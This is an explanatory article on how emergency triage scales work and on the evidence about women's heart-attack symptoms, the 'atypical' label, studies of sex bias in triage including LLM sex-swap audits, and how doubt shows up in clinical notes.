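# Women in emergency triage: "atypical" symptoms, vital-sign norms and the reading of algorithm audits

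## How emergency triage works and how unequal treatment is measured

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they reach an emergency department. Hospitals rely on it when more people arrive than the staff can see at once. A nurse usually sorts patients using a written scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent), and those with a more urgent level see a doctor sooner. *Infirmier Organisateur de l'Accueil IOA* (2020), a guide for triage nurses from the French Society of Emergency Medicine (SFMU), reduces the job to deciding whether a patient can wait without risk.

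Researchers have long compared the triage levels that women and men receive. Some now train software on nurses' triage decisions and test the software instead. To judge their results, a reader needs to know what the nurse does and why it is hard to call any single triage decision right or wrong.

### One patient at the triage desk

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is the five-level triage scale used in 94% of American emergency departments. It belongs to the Emergency Nurses Association, the professional body for emergency nurses in the United States. The current manual, the association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), includes several worked cases. In one, a 28-year-old woman arrives complaining of pain across her abdomen. Her last period was eight weeks ago. She has a temperature of 36.7°C, a pulse of 120 beats a minute, a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute and a blood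 pressure of 92/50.

A nurse using the ESI goes through four decision points in a fixed order. At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or a blood transfusion. If she did, she would be level 1. She does not, so the nurse moves to point B and asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether she is newly confused, and whether she is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these would make her level 2.

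If the answer is no, the nurse estimates at point C how many different kinds of resource the department will use before a doctor can decide whether to admit her or send her home. Blood tests count as one resource however many tubes the nurse draws, a scan counts as another, and tablets and splints don't count. A patient who needs no resources is level 5, one who needs one is level 4, and one who needs two or more is level 3. This patient will need at least two, so she is provisionally level 3.

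At point D, the nurse checks that provisional level by comparing the patient's vital signs with a short list of high-risk values, which older editions called the danger zone. For adults, these are a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20, and an oxygen saturation below 92%. The cut-offs are the same for women and men. The patient exceeds two of the cut-offs, and the nurse moves her up to level 2 because the figures could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy growing outside the womb).

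Nurses have to use judgment when they apply these rules. In another case, a 34-year-old woman has abdominal pain, vomiting and a pulse of 102, with her other vital signs in range. She stays at level 3, although her pulse is above the limit. The association tells nurses to consider the patient's history and medication when interpreting vital signs, since a beta blocker, for instance, can slow a pulse that would otherwise be fast. Nurses also use judgment before they check vital signs. The association lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as a level 2 situation even when the patient is stable, so a nurse who took the missed period seriously could have put the 28-year-old in level 2 at point B. A nurse who overlooked it and skipped the vital signs would have left her at level 3.

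Triage nurses have little time to assess each patient. *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of hospital records, found that triage took 39 seconds on average for level 3 patients and 16 seconds for level 5. Nurses in the study recorded a pulse for only about two thirds of patients in levels 2 and 3.

### What a level means for the wait

The ESI has no target time to a doctor. Other scales do, and the difference matters when researchers compare results across countries.

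The Manchester Triage System was developed in the United Kingdom. *Which low urgent triaged febrile children are suitable for a fast track* describes how a nurse using the system picks one of 52 flow charts based on the patient's complaint, checks for specific signs listed on that chart, and assigns the patient to one of five categories. The maximum waits for a doctor in these categories are 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes.

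The French scale, FRENCH, starts from a default level that experts have set for each complaint, and the nurse moves the patient up or down from there according to vital signs, circumstances and past illness. It has six levels because the SFMU split level 3 into 3A and 3B. On the grid published in SFMU's *FRENCH triage* (2018), a patient with a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) of 100 or less and a pulse above 100 is level 2. The 28-year-old would therefore be level 2 in Bordeaux, the same number as in Boston.

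The same triage level can mean different things on different scales, though. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, a study from Bordeaux, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out that a move from ESI level 3 to level 4 may reflect only that the nurse expects fewer tests. On the French scale, which they consider closer to the Manchester type, a downgrade leads more directly to a longer wait.

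Health authorities can also add time limits to a scale that has none. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes a national system adapted from the ESI, to which a ministerial regulation added the same five limits as Manchester's. Hospitals may miss such limits, so a triage level is better understood as a patient's place in the queue than as a guaranteed waiting time. In the study of nurse-led triage, staff met the target for 23.8% of level 1 patients and 14.7% of level 2 patients, with average gaps of 38 and 44 minutes between triage and the doctor's first entry in the record. Doctors busy with a very sick patient probably type their notes late, so these figures may overstate the real wait.

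### Undertriage, overtriage and the missing answer key

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Undertriage delays treatment and can worsen the patient's prognosis, while overtriage uses staff and beds that other patients need. Guerra-Adames and colleagues note that the two errors are not equivalent, because many triage systems deliberately build in some overtriage as a safety margin against missing someone who is about to deteriorate. If women get more urgent levels than men for one complaint and less urgent levels for another, the two differences therefore do not simply cancel out.

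Both definitions depend on knowing what the condition warranted, but for a real patient nobody has an authoritative answer. Aubrion, Clanet and colleagues (2022) point out in *FRENCH versus ESI* that correct answers exist only for written practice cases, where the designers of a scale have decided the level in advance.

Sixteen experienced French nurses, who had brief training in both scales and no routine practice with either, triaged 60 such cases for each scale. They matched the designers' answer on 59.9% of the FRENCH cases, with 22.5% overtriage and 17.6% undertriage, and on 52.9% of the ESI cases, with 11.5% overtriage and 35.6% undertriage. This is weak evidence that one scale is better, because the two sets of cases differed and the ESI set had twice as many patients in levels 1 and 2. The results do show that triage leaves considerable room for error even when each case has a defined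 answer.

Outside paper cases, researchers rely on substitute measures of accuracy, such as agreement between nurses. But Aubrion, Clanet and Macrez (2023) observe in *Comparison between two triage scales requires testing users* that agreement does not make an answer correct. If two nurses make the same mistake about women, high agreement will hide it.

Another substitute is what happened to the patient afterwards. This is an imperfect measure because the nurse had only the information available at the desk, and a good decision can change the outcome. A person with severe low blood sugar or an allergic reaction may be correctly assigned level 1 and go home the same day. Someone else may look well, wait two hours and turn out to have a serious illness that no reasonable nurse would have spotted. Outcomes are informative when averaged over thousands of patients, but they seldom show whether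 an individual triage decision was correct.

### Bias in the nurse, bias in the rule

Guerra-Adames and colleagues use "sex" for biological and physiological characteristics and "gender" for socially constructed ones. Sex may affect triage by changing the way a disease appears or which blood values are normal, and gender may affect it by changing how a patient talks about pain and how a nurse interprets what the patient says. Most hospital records contain a single field marked male or female, so researchers can rarely separate the two.

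The same researchers define bias narrowly, as different treatment of clinically identical patients without a clinical reason. One possible source is implicit bias, an association that affects a person's judgment without deliberate intent. *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from Inserm, the French national institute for medical research, describes "cognitive shortcuts" that people take when they must decide quickly on incomplete information. Another possible source is a systemic factor, meaning a rule, standard, form or routine that produces unequal results whoever applies it.

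A woman and a man, for example, may both be having a heart attack while their electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) are still normal. In the chest pain row of the French grid, a patient with a normal tracing is level 3B if the pain is of the coronary type and level 4 if it is "atypical".

Suppose both patients describe the same pressure behind the breastbone. A nurse with an implicit bias, who half expects heart attacks to happen to men, attributes the woman's pain to anxiety, classes it as atypical, and assigns her to level 4 while the man gets 3B. Now suppose the woman instead reports an ache between the shoulder blades, and a nurse without that bias classes it as atypical and applies the row exactly as printed. The woman still gets level 4, and any other nurse who read the grid the same way would give her the same level.

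The hospital's statistics would show the same gap in either case, but the remedies are very different. Training might correct the nurse's expectation, whereas only a change to the grid would help the woman with the ache. Symptom studies are needed to find out how often women having heart attacks describe their pain in ways that don't match the textbook.

### Four ways of measuring unequal treatment

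The most common approach is to compare the triage levels given to women and men in a large set of real visits, adjusting statistically for other differences such as age. *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs*, by Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues, did this for 273,151 visits to the Bordeaux hospital, adjusting for the patient's age and the nurse's sex. Men's odds of receiving level 3 rather than the more urgent level 2 were 0.81 times women's, and their odds of receiving level 4 rather than level 3 were 1.15 times women's. Women were therefore more likely than men to be placed at level 3 rather than at level 2 or level 4.

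The paper rightly adds that these differences do not establish mistriage, because the analysis did not adjust for the complaint or the vital signs. If the men who came in had more major injuries and more sprained ankles than the women, the same figures would appear without any bias. Adding variables helps, but if a nurse's expectations have already influenced the recorded complaint, adjusting for the complaint removes part of the bias that the researchers were looking for.

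An experiment avoids the problem of comparing unlike patients. Researchers write one case, change only the patient's sex, and ask nurses or doctors to triage it. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Coisy and others, in which participants saw one standard chest pain case paired with different simulated patients, and gave female and Black patients prompt care less often. Because the case is identical, the patient's appearance must explain any systematic difference. But participants have no crowded waiting room and no real person in front of them, and a result for one case may not apply to another. This kind of experiment also can't show how triage treats women whose symptoms differ from men's, such as a woman with an ache between her shoulder blades, because the woman and the man in it report the same symptoms by design.

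In an outcome test, researchers compare what later happened to women and men who were assigned the same triage level. If women in level 3 die or need intensive care more often than men in level 3, that suggests that women had to be sicker to reach level 2. But each level covers a wide range of risk, so outcomes can differ even when nurses apply the same risk threshold to everyone. For example, nurses might move every patient with more than a 5% risk of dying into level 2. If most men in level 3 have a risk near 4% and most women a risk near 1%, the men will die more often, and the test will wrongly suggest that men were undertriaged. Unequal treatment after triage can also distort the comparison.

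The sex-swap audit is the newest design. Researchers train a large language model, a program that learns patterns from text, to predict the level that nurses gave to past patients. They then change "she" to "he" or the reverse in each record, leave the clinical content alone, and check whether the predicted level changes. Suppose researchers change 100 records from male to female, and 5 move to a less urgent level and 4 to a more urgent one. The flip rate, the share of records whose level changes, is 9%, but the directional skew, the net shift against women, is only 1 percentage point. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found a skew of about that size in Bordeaux.

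An audit like this can cover tens of thousands of records, which no experiment with nurses could, but it measures only the model's sensitivity to words in a file. The model has no access to the patient's face or voice, and it may exaggerate or flatten any pattern in the nurses' records. If a nurse described a woman's symptoms in a way that made them sound minor, they sound just as minor in the version rewritten as male.

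### The two explanations

In their discussion, Guerra-Adames and colleagues say that the recorded patterns may reflect both implicit biases and systemic factors. They add that people often describe women's symptoms as "atypical" and that clinicians frequently assess women's vital signs and other measurements against "reference standards that are not sufficiently adapted to them". They cite no study for either point in that passage. In the Bordeaux team's earlier paper, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues had already suggested that atypical symptoms could lead staff to underestimate urgency in women, and named strokes, heart attacks, appendicitis and some poisonings as examples.

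Both observations sound plausible but need closer examination. The one about symptoms combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that women's symptoms differ from the textbook picture, and that the label "atypical" makes staff treat a case as less urgent.

The ESI and the French grid each use the same adult pulse cut-offs for both sexes, although the Emergency Nurses Association sets separate blood pressure limits for pregnant and postpartum patients. A shared cut-off does not necessarily give women lower priority. If healthy women's pulses ran closer to 100 than men's, a single cut-off at 100 would flag too many women and produce overtriage. The direction of the error has to be worked out separately for each measurement, including blood tests and early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. A sex-swap audit cannot determine that direction,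 because it changes the patient's recorded sex but leaves a pulse of 102 at 102.

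## Heart attack symptoms and the word "atypical"

### Where "typical" came from

The London physician William Heberden named angina pectoris in a lecture in 1768. He described a painful feeling in the breast that comes on while people are walking, especially uphill and soon after a meal, and stops when they stand still. The textbook description of heart pain began as a description of men. Of the nearly one hundred patients with angina Heberden counted in a later book, three were women and one was a boy of twelve.

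In 1979 two American cardiologists, George Diamond and James Forrester, published a method for estimating the chance that a patient had narrowed coronary arteries from the type of chest pain, age and sex. The Diamond-Forrester classification uses three features: discomfort behind the breastbone, onset with exertion or strong emotion, and relief within minutes after rest or nitroglycerin. Pain with all three is typical angina, pain with two is atypical angina, and pain with one or none is non-anginal. For a woman in her fifties, the estimates were about 79% for typical angina, 32% for atypical angina and 8% for non-anginal pain. For a man of that age they were 92%, 59% and 22%. Cardiologists now consider these estimates too high, but atypical angina was clearly a middle category, and the one-in-three chance of coronary disease it implied for a woman in her fifties was a reason to investigate.

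The classification suits a clinic, where people describe pain that comes and goes, but it works badly at a triage desk. Someone having a heart attack may feel pressure behind the breastbone that started while they were watching television and has not eased for an hour. This pain has only one of the three features, so under a strict reading of the classification it is non-anginal.

### Unusual, or unlikely to be the heart

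Emergency researchers kept the words "typical" and "atypical" but changed their definitions. In *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients with Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, a study of older people with heart attacks, "atypical" means without chest pain. Schulte and Mayrovitz (2023), in *Myocardial Infarction Signs and Symptoms*, a review of 74 articles, use it for symptoms less common than chest, arm or jaw pain, including nausea, sweating and shortness of breath. Ferry, Anand and colleagues (2019), in *Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction*, count those three symptoms towards a typical presentation. They reserve "atypical" for pain in the upper abdomen or back, and for pain that burns, stabs or feels like indigestion. Whether women have more atypical symptoms can therefore depend on the definition.

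Clinicians also use "atypical" to mean that the heart is probably not the cause. Cassella (2026), in the science news article *Young Women Are 7 Times More Likely Than Men to Be Sent Home*, warns that a doctor may read an "atypical" pattern this way. Relias Media's *Common Misdiagnoses of Myocardial Infarction* provides some direct evidence. It lists "atypical" chest pain as a non-cardiac diagnosis that emergency doctors gave to patients whose heart attacks they had missed. The French triage grid also fits this meaning, since it assigns "atypical" pain a less urgent level.

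A symptom can be rare in heart attacks and still point strongly to one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, and that a certain ache occurs in 10 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900. Only one in ten heart attack patients has the ache, but 10 of the 28 patients who have it, or 36%, are having a heart attack, compared with 10% of the whole group. A nurse who took "atypical" to mean that a heart attack was less likely would underestimate the risk to a patient with this ache.

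### Healy and the Yentl syndrome

In 1991 Bernadine Healy, a cardiologist and the director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* titled "The Yentl Syndrome", after the Isaac Bashevis Singer heroine who disguises herself as a man in order to study. Healy was commenting on two studies in the same issue, in which women in hospital with coronary disease had fewer angiograms (X-ray images of the heart's arteries) and fewer procedures to restore blood flow than men did. In one of the studies, women had suffered from angina at least as much as men before their heart attacks, yet doctors had referred them for angiograms less often.

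Healy argued that a woman had to show she was just like a man, by having a heart attack or severe coronary artery disease, before she was treated as a man would be.

People now often use "Yentl syndrome" to mean that women get proper care only when their symptoms resemble men's. Healy's argument is slightly different and does not depend on the symptoms differing. If women and men describe their heart attacks in much the same way, the syndrome could still be real, but the explanation would have to be that clinicians respond differently to the same complaint from women and men.

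### How many women report chest pain

Many warnings about "painless" heart attacks in women rely on a figure of 42% from *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation* (Canto, Rogers and colleagues, 2012). The study used a registry of about 2.16 million patients admitted to American hospitals with a confirmed heart attack between 1994 and 2006. According to a summary by the American College of Cardiology (2012), the researchers excluded transfers from other hospitals, patients for whom the heart attack was a secondary diagnosis, and records with missing details. Among the remaining 1,143,513 patients, 42.0% of women and 30.7% of men had arrived without chest pain. The study defined chest pain broadly, including pressure, tightness, and pain in the arm, neck or jaw, according to MDedge's *Painless MI younger women more deadly*.

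That figure did not match the patients some cardiologists saw. In *Reality Check*, a 2012 NEJM blog post, Harlan Krumholz pointed to GRACE, an international registry in which 92% of women and 94% of men had chest pain. Most of the doctors who replied were also surprised, although one who had worked in Brazil and the United States for over twenty years said the figure of two in five women sounded right. Another doctor noted that Canto's group without chest pain could include people who had fainted or whose hearts had stopped.

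The VIRGO study interviewed 2,009 women and 976 men aged 18 to 55 during their hospital stay for a heart attack, at 103 American hospitals. The women were more likely than the men to have at least three further symptoms, such as palpitations, stomach symptoms or pain between the shoulder blades (61.9% against 54.8%), and to have put their symptoms down to stress or anxiety (20.9% against 11.8%).

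The findings most relevant to triage are that 29.5% of the women and 22.1% of the men had sought care for similar symptoms before the heart attack, and that 53% of these women, compared with 37% of these men, said the clinician had not thought the heart was responsible. That is roughly one in six of all the women and one in twelve of all the men. These figures rely on what patients recalled after a diagnosis, and some of the earlier symptoms may have had another cause. Even so, women and men differed much more in how clinicians had responded to them than in whether they had chest pain.

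In a study by Ferry and colleagues, a research nurse at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh interviewed 1,941 patients before they were diagnosed, between 2013 and 2017. An emergency doctor had ordered a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle, for each patient, and the nurse did not know the result. Doctors later reviewed each file and agreed that 90 women and 184 men had had a type 1 heart attack, the kind that starts with disease in a coronary artery itself. By the study's definitions, 77% of these women and 59% of these men had typical pain. Atypical pain was therefore more common in the men, contrary to the usual teaching.

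Van Oosterhout, de Boer and colleagues pooled 27 studies from two decades. All the patients had a confirmed acute coronary syndrome, a term that covers heart attacks and unstable angina (a sudden worsening of angina without death of heart muscle). The title of the European Society of Cardiology's announcement, *Women's heart attack symptoms are not all that different* (2020), is a fair summary of the result. Healio's *ACS presentation may differ in women vs men* (2020) gives the pooled percentages.

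Newer work has not settled on a single figure either:

- *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* (2024) used software to search 5,358 discharge summaries from a hospital in Pakistan, and found symptoms in 3,339 of them.
- *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients* (2025) covers type 1 heart attacks that lack a particular sign on the electrocardiogram, called ST-segment elevation.
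- *Trends in comorbidities and risk factors of patients* (2026) draws on a German registry of first heart attacks in the Augsburg region.

| Source | Patients and method | Women with chest pain | Men with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identification of Gender Differences* | Discharge summaries that mentioned symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Canto and colleagues | Confirmed heart attacks, hospital registry | 58% | 69% |
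| Healio, on van Oosterhout | Confirmed acute coronary syndromes, 27 studies | 74% | 79% |
| *Absence of chest discomfort* | Type 1 heart attacks without ST elevation | 76% | 83% |
| *Trends in comorbidities* | First heart attacks, regional registry | 86% | 87% |
| VIRGO | Confirmed heart attacks at 18 to 55, interviews in hospital | 87% | 90% |
| Ferry and colleagues | Type 1 heart attacks, interviews before diagnosis | 93% | 93% |

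In every row, most women had chest pain. The difference between women and men ranges from zero to about 12 percentage points, and it tends to be largest where chest pain was least common overall.

### Why the gap changes size

Some of the difference comes from who asked about symptoms and how. Ferry and colleagues argue that details are lost when clinicians put patients' words into a record, so a patient who describes "discomfort" or "pressure" can be recorded as having no chest pain. The first two sources in the table relied on such records. The wording of the question also matters. In a study cited by Schulte and Mayrovitz, women and men were equally likely to mention chest pain in answer to an open question, but men reported it more often when the interviewer then asked narrower questions and used a checklist.

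Records cannot be the whole explanation, though. An earlier review by Canto, which *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients* cites, separated large cohorts from small studies and interviews. In the large cohorts, 37% of women and 27% of men had no chest pain, compared with 30% and 17% in the small studies and interviews. Chest pain was more common there, as expected, but the gap between women and men was slightly wider.

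The two studies selected patients differently, which pushes their results in opposite directions. Canto and colleagues included people with confirmed heart attacks, however they were diagnosed, and some were too ill to describe pain. Ferry and colleagues included only people a doctor already suspected of having a heart attack. They acknowledge that patients with less typical symptoms may not have been tested. A woman whose backache made nobody think of her heart would be missing from their data. They also excluded people with ST-segment elevation, who are diagnosed largely from the electrocardiogram. Ferry's 93% is probably too high for women with heart attacks as a whole, and Canto's 58% is probably too low.

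Age explains another part of the difference between the sexes. Women are older on average when they have a heart attack, and older patients of either sex report chest pain less often. Based on the raw percentages in Canto's registry, women's odds of arriving without chest pain were about 1.6 times men's. When Canto and colleagues compared women and men within age bands and adjusted for other differences, the ratio fell to 1.30 below the age of 45, 1.24 between 55 and 64, and 1.03 at 75 and over.

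The type of heart attack can also widen the gap between women and men in reported chest pain. In a type 2 heart attack, another problem, such as a very fast heart rhythm or severe anaemia, starves the heart muscle of oxygen. In Edinburgh, 39 of the 129 heart attacks in women and 38 of the 222 in men were type 2, and both women and men with type 2 reported chest pain less often than those with type 1. A study that mixes the two types will therefore find less chest pain in women partly because a larger share of their heart attacks are type 2.

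These results suggest a real difference of perhaps a few percentage points in comparable patients. The pooled gap of five points is a sensible middle estimate, although it combines studies that have all of the problems above.

### Further symptoms and what a nurse can learn from them

The evidence that women report more symptoms alongside chest pain is more consistent. In van Oosterhout's pooled data, 39% of women and 28% of men had nausea or vomiting, and 48% of women and 40% of men were short of breath. Women also had more than twice the odds of pain between the shoulder blades. Sweating was slightly more common in men.

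Press coverage made some of these differences look larger than they were. The European Society of Cardiology announced that women were "64% more likely" to have nausea or vomiting, a figure that matches the odds ratio. But 39% of women and 28% of men had the symptom, so women were roughly 40% more likely to have it.

Women also report more of these symptoms when they are not having a heart attack. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women* (2022) pooled 15 studies of 10,730 people with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, many of whom probably had something else. Nausea or vomiting was 1.40 times as common in women as in men, and palpitations 1.67 times. This limits what a nurse can infer from either symptom.

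In Edinburgh, Ferry and colleagues recorded whether each patient had any additional symptom, such as nausea, sweating, breathlessness or palpitations. Among patients with a type 1 heart attack, 56 of 90 women (62%) and 94 of 184 men (51%) had at least one. With so few patients, the difference could be chance, but larger studies found a difference in the same direction. Someone who read only those two percentages might tell nurses to be especially alert to a heart attack when a woman has nausea.

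Now consider all 756 women in the study:

| | Type 1 heart attack | No type 1 heart attack | Share with a type 1 heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional symptom | 56 | 400 | 12.3% |
| No additional symptom | 34 | 266 | 11.3% |

Learning that a woman has an additional symptom changes the estimate by one percentage point. Additional symptoms are common in women with heart attacks, but 60% of the women without heart attacks also have one.

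Pain that spread to the arm, neck, jaw or back was somewhat more common in women with heart attacks (72%) than in men with heart attacks (65%), but it was a better indicator of a heart attack in men. Among men, 20% of those with spreading pain were having a type 1 heart attack, compared with 11% of those without it. Among women, the figures were 13% and 9%. This is again because spreading pain was also more common in women without heart attacks (nearly two thirds) than in men without them (fewer than half).

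Ferry and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that typical symptoms predict a heart attack better in women than in men. Having at least three typical features was 1.18 times as common in women with a type 1 heart attack as in women without one, which would raise a woman's probability of a type 1 heart attack from about 12% to 14%. For men, the ratio was 1.09, and the margins of error overlap heavily.

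Ferry and colleagues suggest that additional symptoms may "cloud" a woman's presentation and influence how clinicians interpret it. But the women in Edinburgh who had nausea and breathlessness as well as chest pain were at no lower risk because of the extra symptoms. These numbers therefore don't support a triage nurse giving a woman with chest pain lower priority because her nausea suggests a stomach problem.

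### Retiring the word and keeping the warning

Holli DeVon, a nursing researcher, and colleagues asked in a 2020 paper whether it was time to retire both "typical" and "atypical". The 2021 American chest pain guideline dropped "atypical chest pain", as Gopal, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*. It recommends "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" and "noncardiac" instead, on the grounds that "atypical" does not help find the cause of a pain and that a listener may take it to mean harmless.

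In August 2026 the main international heart societies also discouraged both words, in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include DeVon and Nicholas Mills, who chaired the group for the European society and was also an author of the Edinburgh study. They write that symptoms labelled "atypical" are more common among women and may contribute to delayed diagnosis. In Edinburgh, atypical pain was more common in men, so whether such symptoms are more common among women depends on how "atypical" is defined. The case against the word doesn't depend on that claim. If researchers cannot agree whether sweating is typical, and some clinicians take "atypical" to mean "not the heart" when others mean "less common", the label conveys very little and can do harm.

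The replacement terms are better because they require clinicians to state a judgment about the cause. When a patient's pain is hard to place, the clinician calls it "possibly cardiac", which keeps the heart under consideration. But a nurse who half expects women's chest pain to come from anxiety can still write "noncardiac" as easily as "atypical".

The word "atypical" also still appears in current papers. In their April 2026 editorial *Gender-Based Disparities in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes*, Rance and Kesselman state that women tend to have atypical symptoms and that this may lower clinical suspicion. They also report that over 80% of young women with heart attacks had chest pain, and reasonably conclude that unusual symptoms alone cannot explain the delays in women's care.

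There is a good argument for keeping some kind of warning. If staff read in guidelines only that women and men both have chest pain, they might overlook the patients who do not, and those patients do badly. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (2026), a registry study, 1.3% of heart attack patients with typical chest pain died in hospital, compared with 4.3% of those with atypical chest pain and 9.0% of those with neither chest pain nor pain in the upper abdomen. Mills and colleagues report that diagnosis is more often delayed in patients without pain, but delay is unlikely to account for all of the difference, because these patients may be older or sicker to begin with.

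A warning about women alone would miss many patients who have heart attacks without chest pain. Canto's percentages correspond to about 202,000 such women and 203,000 such men, and the counts are similar because more men than women had heart attacks. Other characteristics matter at least as much as sex. In *Absence of chest discomfort*, the gap was 7 points between women and men, 10 points between patients with and without diabetes, and nearly 18 points between those with and without anaemia. Mills and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to ask systematically about additional symptoms in women, older people and people with diabetes, and remind them that most patients in each of these groups still have chest pain.

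Patients also need to know that chest pain is a common heart attack symptom in women. *Analysis of Clinical and Epidemiological Profiles as Predictors of Complications in Women* (2025) describes 80 women admitted with an acute coronary syndrome. All but three had chest pain, and most described it as oppressive, yet 64% had attributed their symptoms to something other than the heart. Nearly all of those women had the textbook symptom, so a campaign about unusual symptoms might not have helped them.

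### The "seven times" claim

Many popular accounts state that young women are seven times more likely than men to be sent home from an emergency department during a heart attack. Cassella put the claim in a headline in July 2026. *Yentl syndrome*, a feature in the magazine Stylist, applies it to women in general. *Heart attack misdiagnosis in women* (2009), from the patient's blog Heart Sisters, has an early version that gives a clue to the claim's origin. It refers to research in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on more than 10,000 emergency patients, and to women younger than 55.

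That description fits *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope and colleagues, 2000). The study followed 10,689 patients who came to ten American hospitals with chest pain or other symptoms of possible cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Jonathan Abrams's commentary on the study, *Failure to Admit Chest Pain Patients with Acute Ischemia*, gives the dates as May to December 1993 and notes that none of the hospitals was rural.

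Of the patients, 889 had a heart attack and 966 had unstable angina. Doctors mistakenly sent home 19 of those with a heart attack and 22 of those with unstable angina, about 2% of each group. Pope and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with these 41 mistakes. Being a woman under 55 multiplied the odds of being mistakenly sent home by 6.7, which later writers rounded up to seven.

With so few mistakes to analyse, the estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 32.5. If doctors sent home 2% of otherwise similar patients, an odds ratio of 6.7 would mean they sent home about 12% of the younger women. At the ends of the interval, the share would be just under 3% or about 40%. The study gives reasonable evidence that younger women were at higher risk of being sent home, but very little information about how much higher.

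The phrase "during a heart attack" is also wrong, because the 6.7 applies to heart attacks and unstable angina together. When Pope and colleagues analysed heart attacks separately, the characteristics they linked to discharge were a normal or inconclusive electrocardiogram and being nonwhite. Being nonwhite multiplied the odds by 4.5. Abrams reports that doctors failed to admit 5.8% of Black patients with heart attacks and 1.2% of white patients. Popular versions of the study rarely mention this racial difference. The Heart Sisters blog adds that being sent away doubled the risk of dying, but the estimate for heart attacks was 1.9 with an interval from 0.7 to 5.2, so the data were also compatible with no increase.

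The figure of seven is even less informative about emergency departments today, because the patients came in 1993, before hospitals had modern troponin tests, which detect much smaller amounts of heart damage. Later, larger studies support the general direction of the finding. Canadian researchers found in 2007 that women with a heart attack had 2.25 times men's adjusted odds of being discharged from the emergency department (interval 1.75 to 2.90). The University of Leeds describes an analysis of 564,412 patients treated for heart attacks in England and Wales up to 2013, in which nearly a third had a wrong initial diagnosis and women were at greater risk of one than men. A wrong initial diagnosis is a different mistake from sending someone home, so that result cannot be used to revise the figure of seven.

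None of these studies measured triage either. A doctor examines a patient and usually runs tests before deciding whether to discharge her, often hours after the nurse has assigned a triage level. The doctor may wrongly send home a woman who was given an urgent level, or correctly admit one who waited too long to be seen.

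## How women's complaints are written down in medical records

### From the patient's words to the note

Suppose a woman tells a triage nurse that since breakfast it has felt as if a weight is sitting on her chest, that her left arm feels heavy, and that she has barely slept because her mother is ill. The nurse has less than a minute and types one line, which might be "central chest pressure since breakfast, left arm heavy" or "states chest feels 'heavy', anxious, not sleeping, mother unwell". Both lines are true, but a doctor will probably think of the heart after reading about pressure and a heavy arm, and may not after reading about anxiety and lost sleep.

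In the line about anxiety, the nurse didn't mention the arm, quoted the patient's own word, introduced it with "states" and added a label for her mood. Most of these choices can have a good reason. Quotation marks preserve a patient's exact words, but many readers also take them as a sign of doubt. Verbs such as "states", "reports" and "denies", which linguists call evidentials, show that the writer is reporting what someone else said. "Claims" and "insists" also suggest that the writer doesn't quite believe it.

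*Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about the language of notes, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The word "stating" leaves room for suspicion. A better wording isn't always obvious. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, suggest replacing "She claims her last drink was 3 weeks ago" with "Her last drink was 3 weeks ago". That removes the doubt but asserts something the doctor cannot know. "She says" would be more accurate, but Lee and colleagues count "says" as an expression of doubt too.

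Labels are harder for a patient to correct because she may never see them. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of mental health assessments in emergency departments, describes a woman whose suicide attempt was recorded as "impulsive", although she disagreed. Such descriptions usually go unchallenged, and the next clinician may underestimate the risk.

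### Counting doubtful language by sex and race

If clinicians doubt women more than men, their notes about women might contain more of this language. Beach and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, used software to search 9,251 notes that 165 doctors at an outpatient clinic wrote about 3,374 patients. They counted quotation marks, evidentials, and "judgment words" such as "claims" and "insists", and adjusted for some doctors using this language more than others.

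Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one American hospital for terms such as "noncompliant", "belligerent" and "drug seeking". They found that 2.5% of the notes contained at least one of the terms.

The evidence closest to triage comes from Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*. They used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to flag discrediting, judgmental, stereotyping or stigmatising passages in 50,000 notes by emergency doctors and nurses in New York. It flagged 6.5% of the notes, and human reviewers agreed with 84% of the flags they checked.

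| Source | Language counted | Women compared with men | Black compared with white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Testimonial Injustice* | Any quotation | Odds 1.22 times as high | Odds 1.48 times as high |
| *Testimonial Injustice* | Any judgment word | No difference found | Odds 1.25 times as high |
| *Testimonial Injustice* | Number of evidentials | No difference found | 0.32 more per note |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Any stigmatising term | 0.20 percentage points lower, compatible with no difference | 0.67 percentage points higher |
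| Apakama and colleagues | Any passage flagged by GPT-4 | About 4.6% of notes against 8.7% | 8.3% of notes against 6.0% |

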